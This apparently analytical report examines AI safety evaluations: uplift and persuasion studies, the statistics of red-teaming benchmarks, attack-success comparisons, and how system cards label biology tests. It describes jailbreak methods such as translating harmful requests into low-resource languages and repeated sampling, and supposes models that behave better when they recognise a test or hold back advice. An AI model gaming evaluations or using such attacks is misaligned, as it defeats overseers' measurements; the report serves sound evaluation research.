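Participants in an uplift study use the AI, while persuasion studies test whether the AI can influence their participants. Persuasion studies can still support a claim about uplift, but the benefit goes to whoever deploys the AI, and that person usually isn't in the experiment.

Anthropic tested this kind of risk without human participants by having a helpful-only Mythos Preview run two influence campaigns on simulated social media. This version met 59.5% and 42.1% of the success criteria. The model with its full safety training scored near 0%, mostly because it refused. Anthropic interprets higher scores as greater "potential uplift to a malicious actor", but the test did not measure actual uplift, since no malicious actor or real audience took part.

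*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in real people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The software randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the proposal, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something non-political. Participants with a persuader did not know whether it was a person or an AI.

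Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 percentage points compared with the neutral chat. It beat champion debaters by 6.0 points. In the third experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, even though the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and had received the topics a week in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also investigated why AI did better. When they limited an AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, whether or not it was true.

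The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Among the people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not hold for conversations in person or with people they trust.

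The control group in these experiments also talked to an AI, so that the comparison would isolate the effect of being persuaded. The human persuaders were the comparison without AI. A campaign that would otherwise do nothing gains the AI's whole effect, while one that would otherwise hire canvassers gains only the difference between the AI and human persuaders, which was 5.9 points in the third experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also had some people read a fixed message written by AI. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive, but that figure measures the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, since AI produced both.

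*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would probably count these experiments among its trials, because it includes effects on human behaviour and wellbeing as well as on performance. The experiments also resemble capability tests. Hackenburg and colleagues used elicitation when they instructed the models to use the strategies that earlier research had found most effective, and the changes in participants' opinions served as the score.

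The outcome measured in such a test limits the claims it can support. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that measured both opinions and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated, so a large change in opinion would not show that people will act on it.

Titles can mislead too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. They ranked the models, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least, but their study is not a benchmark in the usual sense because its subjects were people.

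### The five answers side by side

The table gives the answers for each test as applied to Mythos Preview, except in the last row, which covers the models in the persuasion experiments.

| Test | Model or person measured? | Safeguards on? | Does the tester adapt? | Comparison without the AI? | Claim drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | The model, through experts' ratings | No | Yes | No, only the wording of the scale | The model saves experts time but offers no world-class insight |
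| Protocol trial | People | No | Participants do, but the task is fixed | Yes, six people | The model's users wrote better protocols but missed the criterion |
| Five runs by the model alone | The model | No | No | Only through the protocol trial | The model still makes critical errors when it has more tools |
| Scenario "uplift trial" | People, all with the model | No | Participants do, but the task is fixed | No, only graders' judgement and earlier models | The model can't replace expertise |
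| Agent Red Teaming benchmark | The model | Yes, at least the safety training | No, though the original contestants did | Not relevant | How likely known attacks are to succeed |
| Influence campaigns | The model | No, then yes | No | No | The model has some potential to help a malicious actor |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People, as targets | Probably, since nothing suggests their removal | The AI does, but the procedure is fixed | Yes, human persuaders | AI out-persuades experts in text conversations |

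These answers describe the tests better than their names do. The name "red-teaming" suggests an attack on a defence, but nobody attacked one in the expert exercise, and nobody adapts when replaying the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. In Anthropic's card, both tests with "uplift trial" in their names measured people, but only one had a control group. The expert exercise has more in common with the model's solo runs than with the benchmark, because the exercise and the solo runs both assess what a model without safeguards can do.

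Separate answers also work better for studies with several parts. The protocol trial compared people with and without AI, compared two models, and tested one model alone. A single name would leave out at least two of these. For a similar reason, Goemans and colleagues state a separate claim, with its own evidence, for each evaluation set-up, even when the underlying task is the same.

Still, the five questions don't cover how many people took part, who they were, how the researchers assigned them or how graders scored the work. The protocol trial and the persuasion experiments both measured people and had a comparison without AI, but the trial had a control group of six, while the persuasion experiments involved thousands of randomly assigned participants. Some answers also need more than a yes or no, as the two meanings of "without safeguards" show. Adding questions would make the scheme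 slower to use.

### Why the names are still needed

Legislators need names to put in statutes, and officials skimming a safety report need headings. A company can also work out what sort of people to hire from the term "red-teaming", but not from a list of attributes. The EU's Code of Practice would be harder to use if it replaced its list of methods with every combination of attributes, and new designs would keep appearing that fit none of them.

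These are good reasons to keep the names, but not to use them alone. A law that required only an "uplift study" would be as open to interpretation as one that required only red-teaming, because Anthropic's scenario trial, in which everybody had the model, might satisfy it. The legislator could prevent this by adding a clause, as easy to read as the name, that requires a comparison group working without the model.

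A bare name misleads quick readers most, because they are unlikely to check the methods. Slightly longer headings would help. Anthropic could have called its first exercise "expert ratings of a helpful-only model" and its fourth "plans by ten biologists, all using the model". Both fit on one line of a contents page, and neither would lead an official to expect an attack on the safeguards or a control group.

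## What each kind of result can prove

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives a dangerous request. A benchmark of 520 such requests would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time. A program that repeated one request 10,000 times would get at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time. If the model gave its users a moderate benefit when its safeguards were off, an uplift trial with ten people per group would probably miss it. The developer could truthfully report a clean benchmark, a successful attack and no significant uplift for the same model, because the benchmark measures how often harmful answers occur, the attack tests whether they are possible and the trial measures how much people gain.

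### How much a clean benchmark rules out

If a model responds harmfully to a proportion *p* of test prompts and the trials are independent, the chance that it responds harmlessly to all *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a harm rate of 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at 299 prompts. An evaluator therefore needs 299 trials with no harmful responses to reject a 1% harm rate at the usual 5% level. This doesn't mean that the model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, because that chance also depends on how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the test.

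The table gives the chance of a clean result for rarer harms and larger benchmarks.

| True harm rate | 299 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight test suites with this standard. Seven had at least 299 prompts, but even the largest, with 2,100, had too few to make a 0.1% harm rate implausible. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a company that sells security testing and so could benefit from doubts about simpler tests. This possible conflict of interest matters little for the derivations, which anyone can check with a calculator, and Kaur also argues against dismissing benchmarks as worthless.

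Medical researchers have long had a shortcut for this calculation. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3 ÷ *n*. If a model complies with none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper limit for its compliance rate is about 0.57%, or one in 174. This limit is not an estimate of the actual rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can make side effects nobody has seen look more common than they are.

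A failure rate ceiling of 0.57% may still allow a lot of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If a model received a million requests like those in AdvBench, it could give as many as 5,700 harmful answers despite a clean result on the benchmark.

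The medical guide also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. The equivalent question for an AI test is how reliably the judge (the person or program that marks the answers) recognises harm. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, a model with a 1% harm rate has about a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts with no harm detected, compared with 5% if the judge catches every harmful answer.

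### Telling two harm rates apart

A developer often wants to show that a new model is safer than some standard, such as half as likely to cause harm. The likelihood ratio measures how well a result supports such a claim. It is the probability of the result if the model has the higher harm rate, divided by its probability if the model has the lower one. For a clean run of *n* prompts, with a higher rate *p*₁ and a lower rate *p*₀, the ratio is

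[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*.

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 strongly favours the lower rate.

Kaur considers a test in which a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, and compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would get this result 59.4% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The same result distinguishes much better between rates of 1% and 0.5%. The ratio is then 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

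The ratio a regulator should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily, and starts out thinking the two harm rates being compared are equally likely. Kaur shows that this regulator should require a ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, but 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

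In Kaur's comparison, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model would be expected to give two or three harmful answers at 0.5% and about five at 1%. The comparison therefore does not mean that a clean run would outweigh a failure. At 0.1%, a single harmful answer does favour the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run.

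These limits apply to counting harmful answers, but other methods are more efficient. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled answers from the altered model, then weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas an evaluator counting failures would need about 30,000 harmless answers in a row to make such a rate implausible. The method needs access to the model's internals, so most outside testers could not use it on a commercial model.

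Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even if it had not yet done so. They then used the ten riskiest queries to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but a tenfold error is large for someone certifying a model as safe.

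### What a successful or failed attack proves

One reproduced failure in red-teaming proves that a model can produce the forbidden output, however many other prompts fail to elicit it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". But the failure doesn't show how often the model produces such output, because the testers were searching for it. They may have found the only wording in a million that works, or one of thousands.

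Angell and colleagues' results show how much the possibility of a harmful answer can differ from its frequency. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 undisguised harmful requests. The model's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. A user who asks once faces a risk much closer to 1.6%.

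Some of the 74% may come from judging errors. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that choosing among many answers amplifies a judge's false alarms. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm after 10,000 tries each, even if none had. A tester who wants to prove that a failure is possible should therefore reproduce it and have a person check it.

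A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would have succeeded more often on an unsafe model. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure has a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11.

Evidence of this kind is often measured in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A ratio of one-ninth provides log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of evidence and would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. An evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to get as much evidence from a benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

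If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, it is equally likely to fail against either kind. A failure then has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. A high success rate therefore doesn't make an attack a good test of safety. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the point and did not measure them.

Red-teamers rarely know either percentage. They can estimate the first with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability or weakness. If testers fail to find it there, their failure to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur observes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The success rate on safe models is even harder to estimate, because testers would need a model already known to be safe.

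If an expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, testers have to count them as one trial because the messages aren't independent. For a second trial, someone has to start again, preferably a different person who doesn't know what the first one tried.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a safety report lists attack success rates of 40% for an old model and 20% for a new one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this comparison supports a claim about safety only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity (which they call conceptual coherence) and each does so accurately (measurement validity).

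Their main example of incoherence is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two ways to attack a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second. But the first method got 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the best one passed the judge, while the second got only one answer. If each answer had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries would produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that the first method is the better attack.

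Simply repeating a request can appear nearly as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests 50 times each to a smaller Llama 2 model set to give highly varied answers, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new attack should clearly have to do better than repetition.

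The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. In Angell and colleagues' test, the success rate was 1.6% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, when each gave one answer per request. After 10,000 answers per request, it was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. A developer could choose the number of tries that makes its product look safer, so a report should state that number next to the success rate.

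Even when both tests use the same number of tries, measurement can go wrong because some prompts in published collections of harmful requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, and found only one where answering would clearly break it. A prompt in another category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it is being helpful, but the test counts the answer as a successful attack.

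A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured success rates are on average 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of the successes against the first model and wrongly counted 16% of the failures as successes, but recognised 90% and wrongly counted 30% for the second. The second model looks less safe only because the judge counts more of the attacks on it as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

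Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger effect in a real experiment. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The success rate was 96.0% under a simple judge that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 were only translations of the request back into English. The simple judge was wrong to count those as successes, but nobody has established how accurate the stricter judge is.

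A developer can still reasonably claim that one version of a model resists certain attacks better than another if it runs the same attacks on both, with the same prompts, settings and number of tries, and checks the judge's errors on both. The claim doesn't cover attacks the developer didn't run.

### How small an effect an uplift trial can detect

The precision of an uplift trial depends mainly on how many people take part and how much their results vary. Researchers often express the effect as *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an improvement of 10 points gives *d* = 0.5.

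A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true effect is *d*. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, from the standard formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

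Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group. With ten people per group, the rule puts the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect at *d* = √(16 ÷ 10), or about 1.26, and an exact calculation gives about 1.3. An effect that large would put the average person with AI ahead of roughly 90% of the people without it. If the true effect were 0.5, a trial with ten people per group would have less than a one in five chance of detecting it.

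The problem is just as bad when the outcome is success or failure. If one of ten people succeeds without AI and six of ten succeed with it, the difference is 50 percentage points. Yet a standard exact test gives a two-sided probability of 5.7% that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, so the researchers would have to report "no significant uplift".

That phrase can mean very little after a small trial. Even if the two groups of ten had the same average, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of zero, so the data would be compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that researchers need about 193 people per group to estimate an effect to within 0.2 standard deviations.

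Small trials can also overestimate effects. With ten people per group, the measured difference must be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If AI's true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result in its favour will therefore be at least nearly double the true effect. A developer that acts only on significant results from small trials will miss most moderate effects and overestimate the ones it finds.

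*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers who have no better evidence to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 100 to 180 people per group at the usual 5% significance threshold, or about 170 to 300 at the 0.5% threshold the guidelines use. Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes roughly four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all. Few developers could run trials this large for every new model.

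### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculations for benchmarks assume that trials are independent, but the prompts in a benchmark are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 520 prompts come in families of 25, and the correlation between answers within a family is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. The chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes then rises from 0.5% to about 21%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate, but clustering makes a clean result weaker evidence than it appears.

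A test report may not contain enough information to make the correction. Kaur points to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts.

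Uplift trials have a similar problem when researchers measure each participant at several points, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Ten measurements of one person are not equivalent to one measurement of each of ten people, because someone who is good at one step is probably good at others. Results from participants who share tips are not independent either.

The calculations also assume that test prompts resemble real use. Without that assumption, a clean benchmark result sets no limit on harm after release, since the harmful requests could all be of a kind that the benchmark omits. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real conversations and found that benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to what users wrote. But the conversations were mostly ordinary, and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection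 of real attacks that could show whether the benchmarks imitate them successfully.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed earlier users' conversations using a new model to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Their summary on LessWrong reports that, for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This is good evidence that realistic prompts matter for common problems, but the method is less helpful for a rare attack that no earlier user had tried.

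Finally, the calculations assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models with public weights represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. A simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use.

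If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more test prompts may not help. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, recognises 90% of the prompts, and otherwise has a harm rate of 1%. Only about 30 of the 299 prompts then measure its ordinary behaviour, and it has a 74% chance of passing. If it recognises every prompt, it will pass a benchmark of any size, and the likelihood ratio for a clean result will be 1.

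Red-teamers face the same difficulty if the new model recognises tests but their positive control doesn't, because they will overestimate their chance of finding a flaw. In an uplift trial, the measured benefit would be too small if the model held back its best advice. But a harmful answer still proves that the model can produce one, even if the model was behaving more safely than usual.

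## Why differing terms make safety reports hard to compare

Suppose two companies' safety reports both contain the sentence "red-teaming found no meaningful uplift". At the first company, three biologists questioned a helpful-only model for two days and rated its advice no higher than a textbook's. At the second, 200 crowdworkers spent an hour each attacking the finished product, and its filters stopped nearly every dangerous request. The same sentence describes what the model knows in the first report and how well the product's filters work in the second.

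To compare the two sentences, a reader would need to know who the testers were, which version of the model they used, which safeguards were on, what tools the people and the model had, what the company compared the results with, and what result it would have considered meaningful. Recent reports on biological risk show how much each of these facts matters.

### Six facts behind a result

Even which version of a model was tested can be unclear. Anthropic begins its summary of findings on Mythos 5.1 by saying that it ran all the evaluations in its risk section on the model's final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second passage is more specific and probably accurate, but someone who read only the first would attribute those scores to the wrong version.

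The safeguards active during a test can reverse its result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, assessed several variants of the model that OpenAI had supplied with different protections. An early variant, with the surrounding biology filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Depending on the variant, it was therefore accurate that autumn to say either that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused or that it always did.

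Scores also depend on which tools a model can use. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a SecureBio test called World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model had used web search for the first score, while the models it was compared with had not. The difference of 2.4 percentage points is small, but many of the gaps between successive models are also small.

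The choice of testers changed how dangerous Mythos 5.1 looked. Expert red-teamers rated the catastrophic scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible. Anthropic also gave similar instructions to its STEM Fellows, an internal group with scientific training, whose plans were only marginally feasible. A report that included only one of these exercises would leave a very different impression.

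Anthropic relied partly on participants' opinions to compare work done with the model to work done without it. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done it without the model, which may be true, but no team tried the task without it.

The same score can also be the top mark on one scale and a poor one on another. In the expert red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, the maximum feasibility rating was 3, which meant that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. For Mythos 5.2, two months later, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that no submission in a planning exercise had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

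### How Anthropic and OpenAI report on biology

Anthropic and OpenAI organise their biology tests differently. Anthropic sorts them by threat model, with CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for the development of new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts them by the capability level they inform, "High" or "Critical", and has a third group called "additional informational assessments".

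OpenAI and Anthropic use different names for attacks on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, under "Robustness". Anthropic uses "safeguards robustness testing" in its cybersecurity chapter and "external red teaming" for attempts to hijack its agents. In its biology chapter, "expert red teaming" doesn't involve attacking the safeguards. Searching for "red teaming" would therefore turn up the wrong evidence for a reader who wants to know how well either company's biology filters hold.

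*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, a newer test of whether a model can invent methods for computational biology. OpenAI says the test measures the model's "propensity" to develop accurate and novel approaches. Safety testers would usually call this a capability, because the evaluator asks for the method and checks how good it is.

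The table lists what each company calls some of its tests, what the testers did, and what a reader could not guess from the name.

| Report and name of test | What the testers did | What the name leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: "expert red teaming" | Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model, then rated its help and the scenarios' feasibility | Nobody attacked the safeguards or worked without the model |
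| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: "uplift trials" | Anthropic lists them among its methods, but its results describe no group without the model | What the comparison was |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: "beneficial red teaming tabletop exercise" | Biologists paired with AI specialists planned a crop's defence | Nobody played an attacker |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: "black-box RNA sequence design" | The model predicted how RNA sequences would score and designed new ones; 57 people had done the same task | How much time and computing the model had |
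| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2: bacteriophage and rare-earth scenarios | 16 people worked on each with the model, and graders estimated how long the work would take without it | The time saved is an estimate |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6: "biorisk knowledge" | The model answered each question 32 times, and its most frequent answer counted | Whether a refusal counts as correct |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra: "Bio-Probe" | The model estimated the probability that an experiment would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results | The test is about forecasting experiments, not weapons |
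| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra: "lab automation evaluation" | The model worked through laboratory tasks with harmless organisms | The laboratory was simulated |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra: "screening-evasion benchmark" | SecureBio tested variants with different safeguards | Whether a low score means refusal or inability |

The second row shows the most serious gap for anyone studying uplift. Anthropic mentions uplift trials twice in its biology chapter and draws on them in its conclusions, but its account of the tests with people covers only the expert sessions, the STEM Fellows and the crop exercise. Readers cannot tell whether the trials included a control group.

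Tests with the same name can differ. Anthropic lists a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction", and so does OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). In it, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic ran its version under five conditions, varying the training data the model received and its access to a specialised protein model, so "the capsid score" could refer to any of five results from Anthropic alone. To compare one of them with OpenAI's result, a reader would have to match the condition, the virus sequences and the scoring.

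OpenAI has changed a published test while keeping most of its name. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that the company converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory procedures, to open-ended questions for its o3 model. OpenAI wanted to make the test harder and more realistic, and the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum sensibly labels a test "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". Readers still can't compare its scores directly with scores on the original, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

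### The Mythos 5.1 decision and expert judgement

In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. The automated tests alone would not have led to this conclusion. Anthropic judged that the model matched the top human participants on the RNA task, and it outperformed the reference program on the capsid task. The deciding evidence came from people who worked with the model. They saw few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from real papers, and confident estimates with no sign of uncertainty.

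Outside critics agreed that the model probably falls short, but objected that the decision depended on the opinions of very few experts. For example, the three chemistry ratings were 3, 3 and 0 out of 4, giving a median of 3 and a mean of 2. If one of the chemists who gave a 3 had given a 0 instead, the median would have been 0. With only three raters, the company's choice of experts can affect the result as much as the model's abilities do.

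The critics also questioned whether Anthropic had drawn out the model's full ability on the RNA task. People had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which the critics considered far cheaper than a specialist's time. AISI allowed 100 times as many tokens on its cyber ranges. Anthropic also ran a second version with 24 hours, two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This suggests that the basic version understated the model's ability, although the earlier reports may have helped more than the extra time.

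Anthropic gives good reasons for relying on experts. It considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient, because they are limited in time and designed to draw out particular skills. They may miss a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive, or the complications of using a model in a real laboratory. A test with an answer key would also struggle to detect the weaknesses that decided the matter, such as a model proposing much the same design however people prompt it.

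These are good reasons to consult experts, but they don't justify consulting so few. The evidence may also be biased. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only variant that the red-teamers used. If so, the testing understated the model's abilities, which could lead to wrongly deciding that it falls below a threshold. Anthropic says similar weaknesses are easy to see in Mythos 5.1 itself, but that the problem modestly lowers its confidence.

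The blogger thezvi made a related complaint about the 5.2 card. He agreed that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but called such marginal decisions "a function of vibes" and asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold. For Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic had stated how many experts would have to give its top rating. The biology chapter of the September card explains the rating scale but doesn't repeat that rule or give a new one. If Anthropic published such a rule before the tests, the experts would still make the judgement, and readers could see whether the company had changed its standard.

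The critics also asked for someone outside Anthropic to check its conclusion on chemical and biological weapons, using evidence that the public can't see. Outsiders had contributed to the Mythos 5.1 tests. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the RNA and capsid tasks and graded the RNA designs, and the consultancy Frontier Design Group worked on the crop exercise. But grading one task is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the conclusion. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers of the underlying model. Outside biology teams can also prompt fixes, as SecureBio did when its finding led OpenAI to fix its model's refusals before release.

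### How readers go wrong

Two results can sound the same but measure different things. Mythos 5.1 did poorly on Anthropic's DNA screening test, satisfying all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. GPT-6.2 Astra with all its safeguards active would also score poorly on SecureBio's screening test, because it refused every request. Someone summarizing these results could truthfully write that both models "failed to evade DNA screening", but Mythos's score mainly reflects its ability, while Astra's would reflect safeguards that an attacker might get past.

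Results from different tests can also look comparable because their thresholds share a number. Mythos 5.1 passed the 0.80 mark on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on biorisk questions that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, where 80% indicates High capability. The two 80% marks are otherwise unrelated, so these scores don't show that the models are about equally capable. Anthropic's tasks require a model to design a complicated process from beginning to end, while OpenAI's questions check its knowledge.

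Reports can just as easily make equally capable models look different. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did no further training, but set the model to refuse less and restricted it to approved organisations. When refusals counted as wrong answers, it scored 78.3% on the biorisk questions, against 63.3% for Astra. A reader who didn't know that the two models shared the same weights might conclude that OpenAI had taught the new one a good deal of dangerous biology.

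Most of that gap comes from refusals. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives about 89% for Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6. This adjustment is rough, since the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest and OpenAI may have counted refusals differently from answers, but it is a better guide to the two products' knowledge than the original scores.

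Filters also change between releases. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. If a tester sent the same borderline questions to both products, the newer one would probably answer more of them even if both models had the same knowledge.

The definition of a single word can decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold. When OpenAI wants to estimate the ability that safety training may be hiding, it counts each refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% under this rule, but 78.3% when refusals did not count as correct, which is below the 80% threshold. OpenAI's rule is cautious because it assumes the model knew every answer it withheld. A company that used the ordinary definition of "correct" could report the same model as below the same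 threshold.

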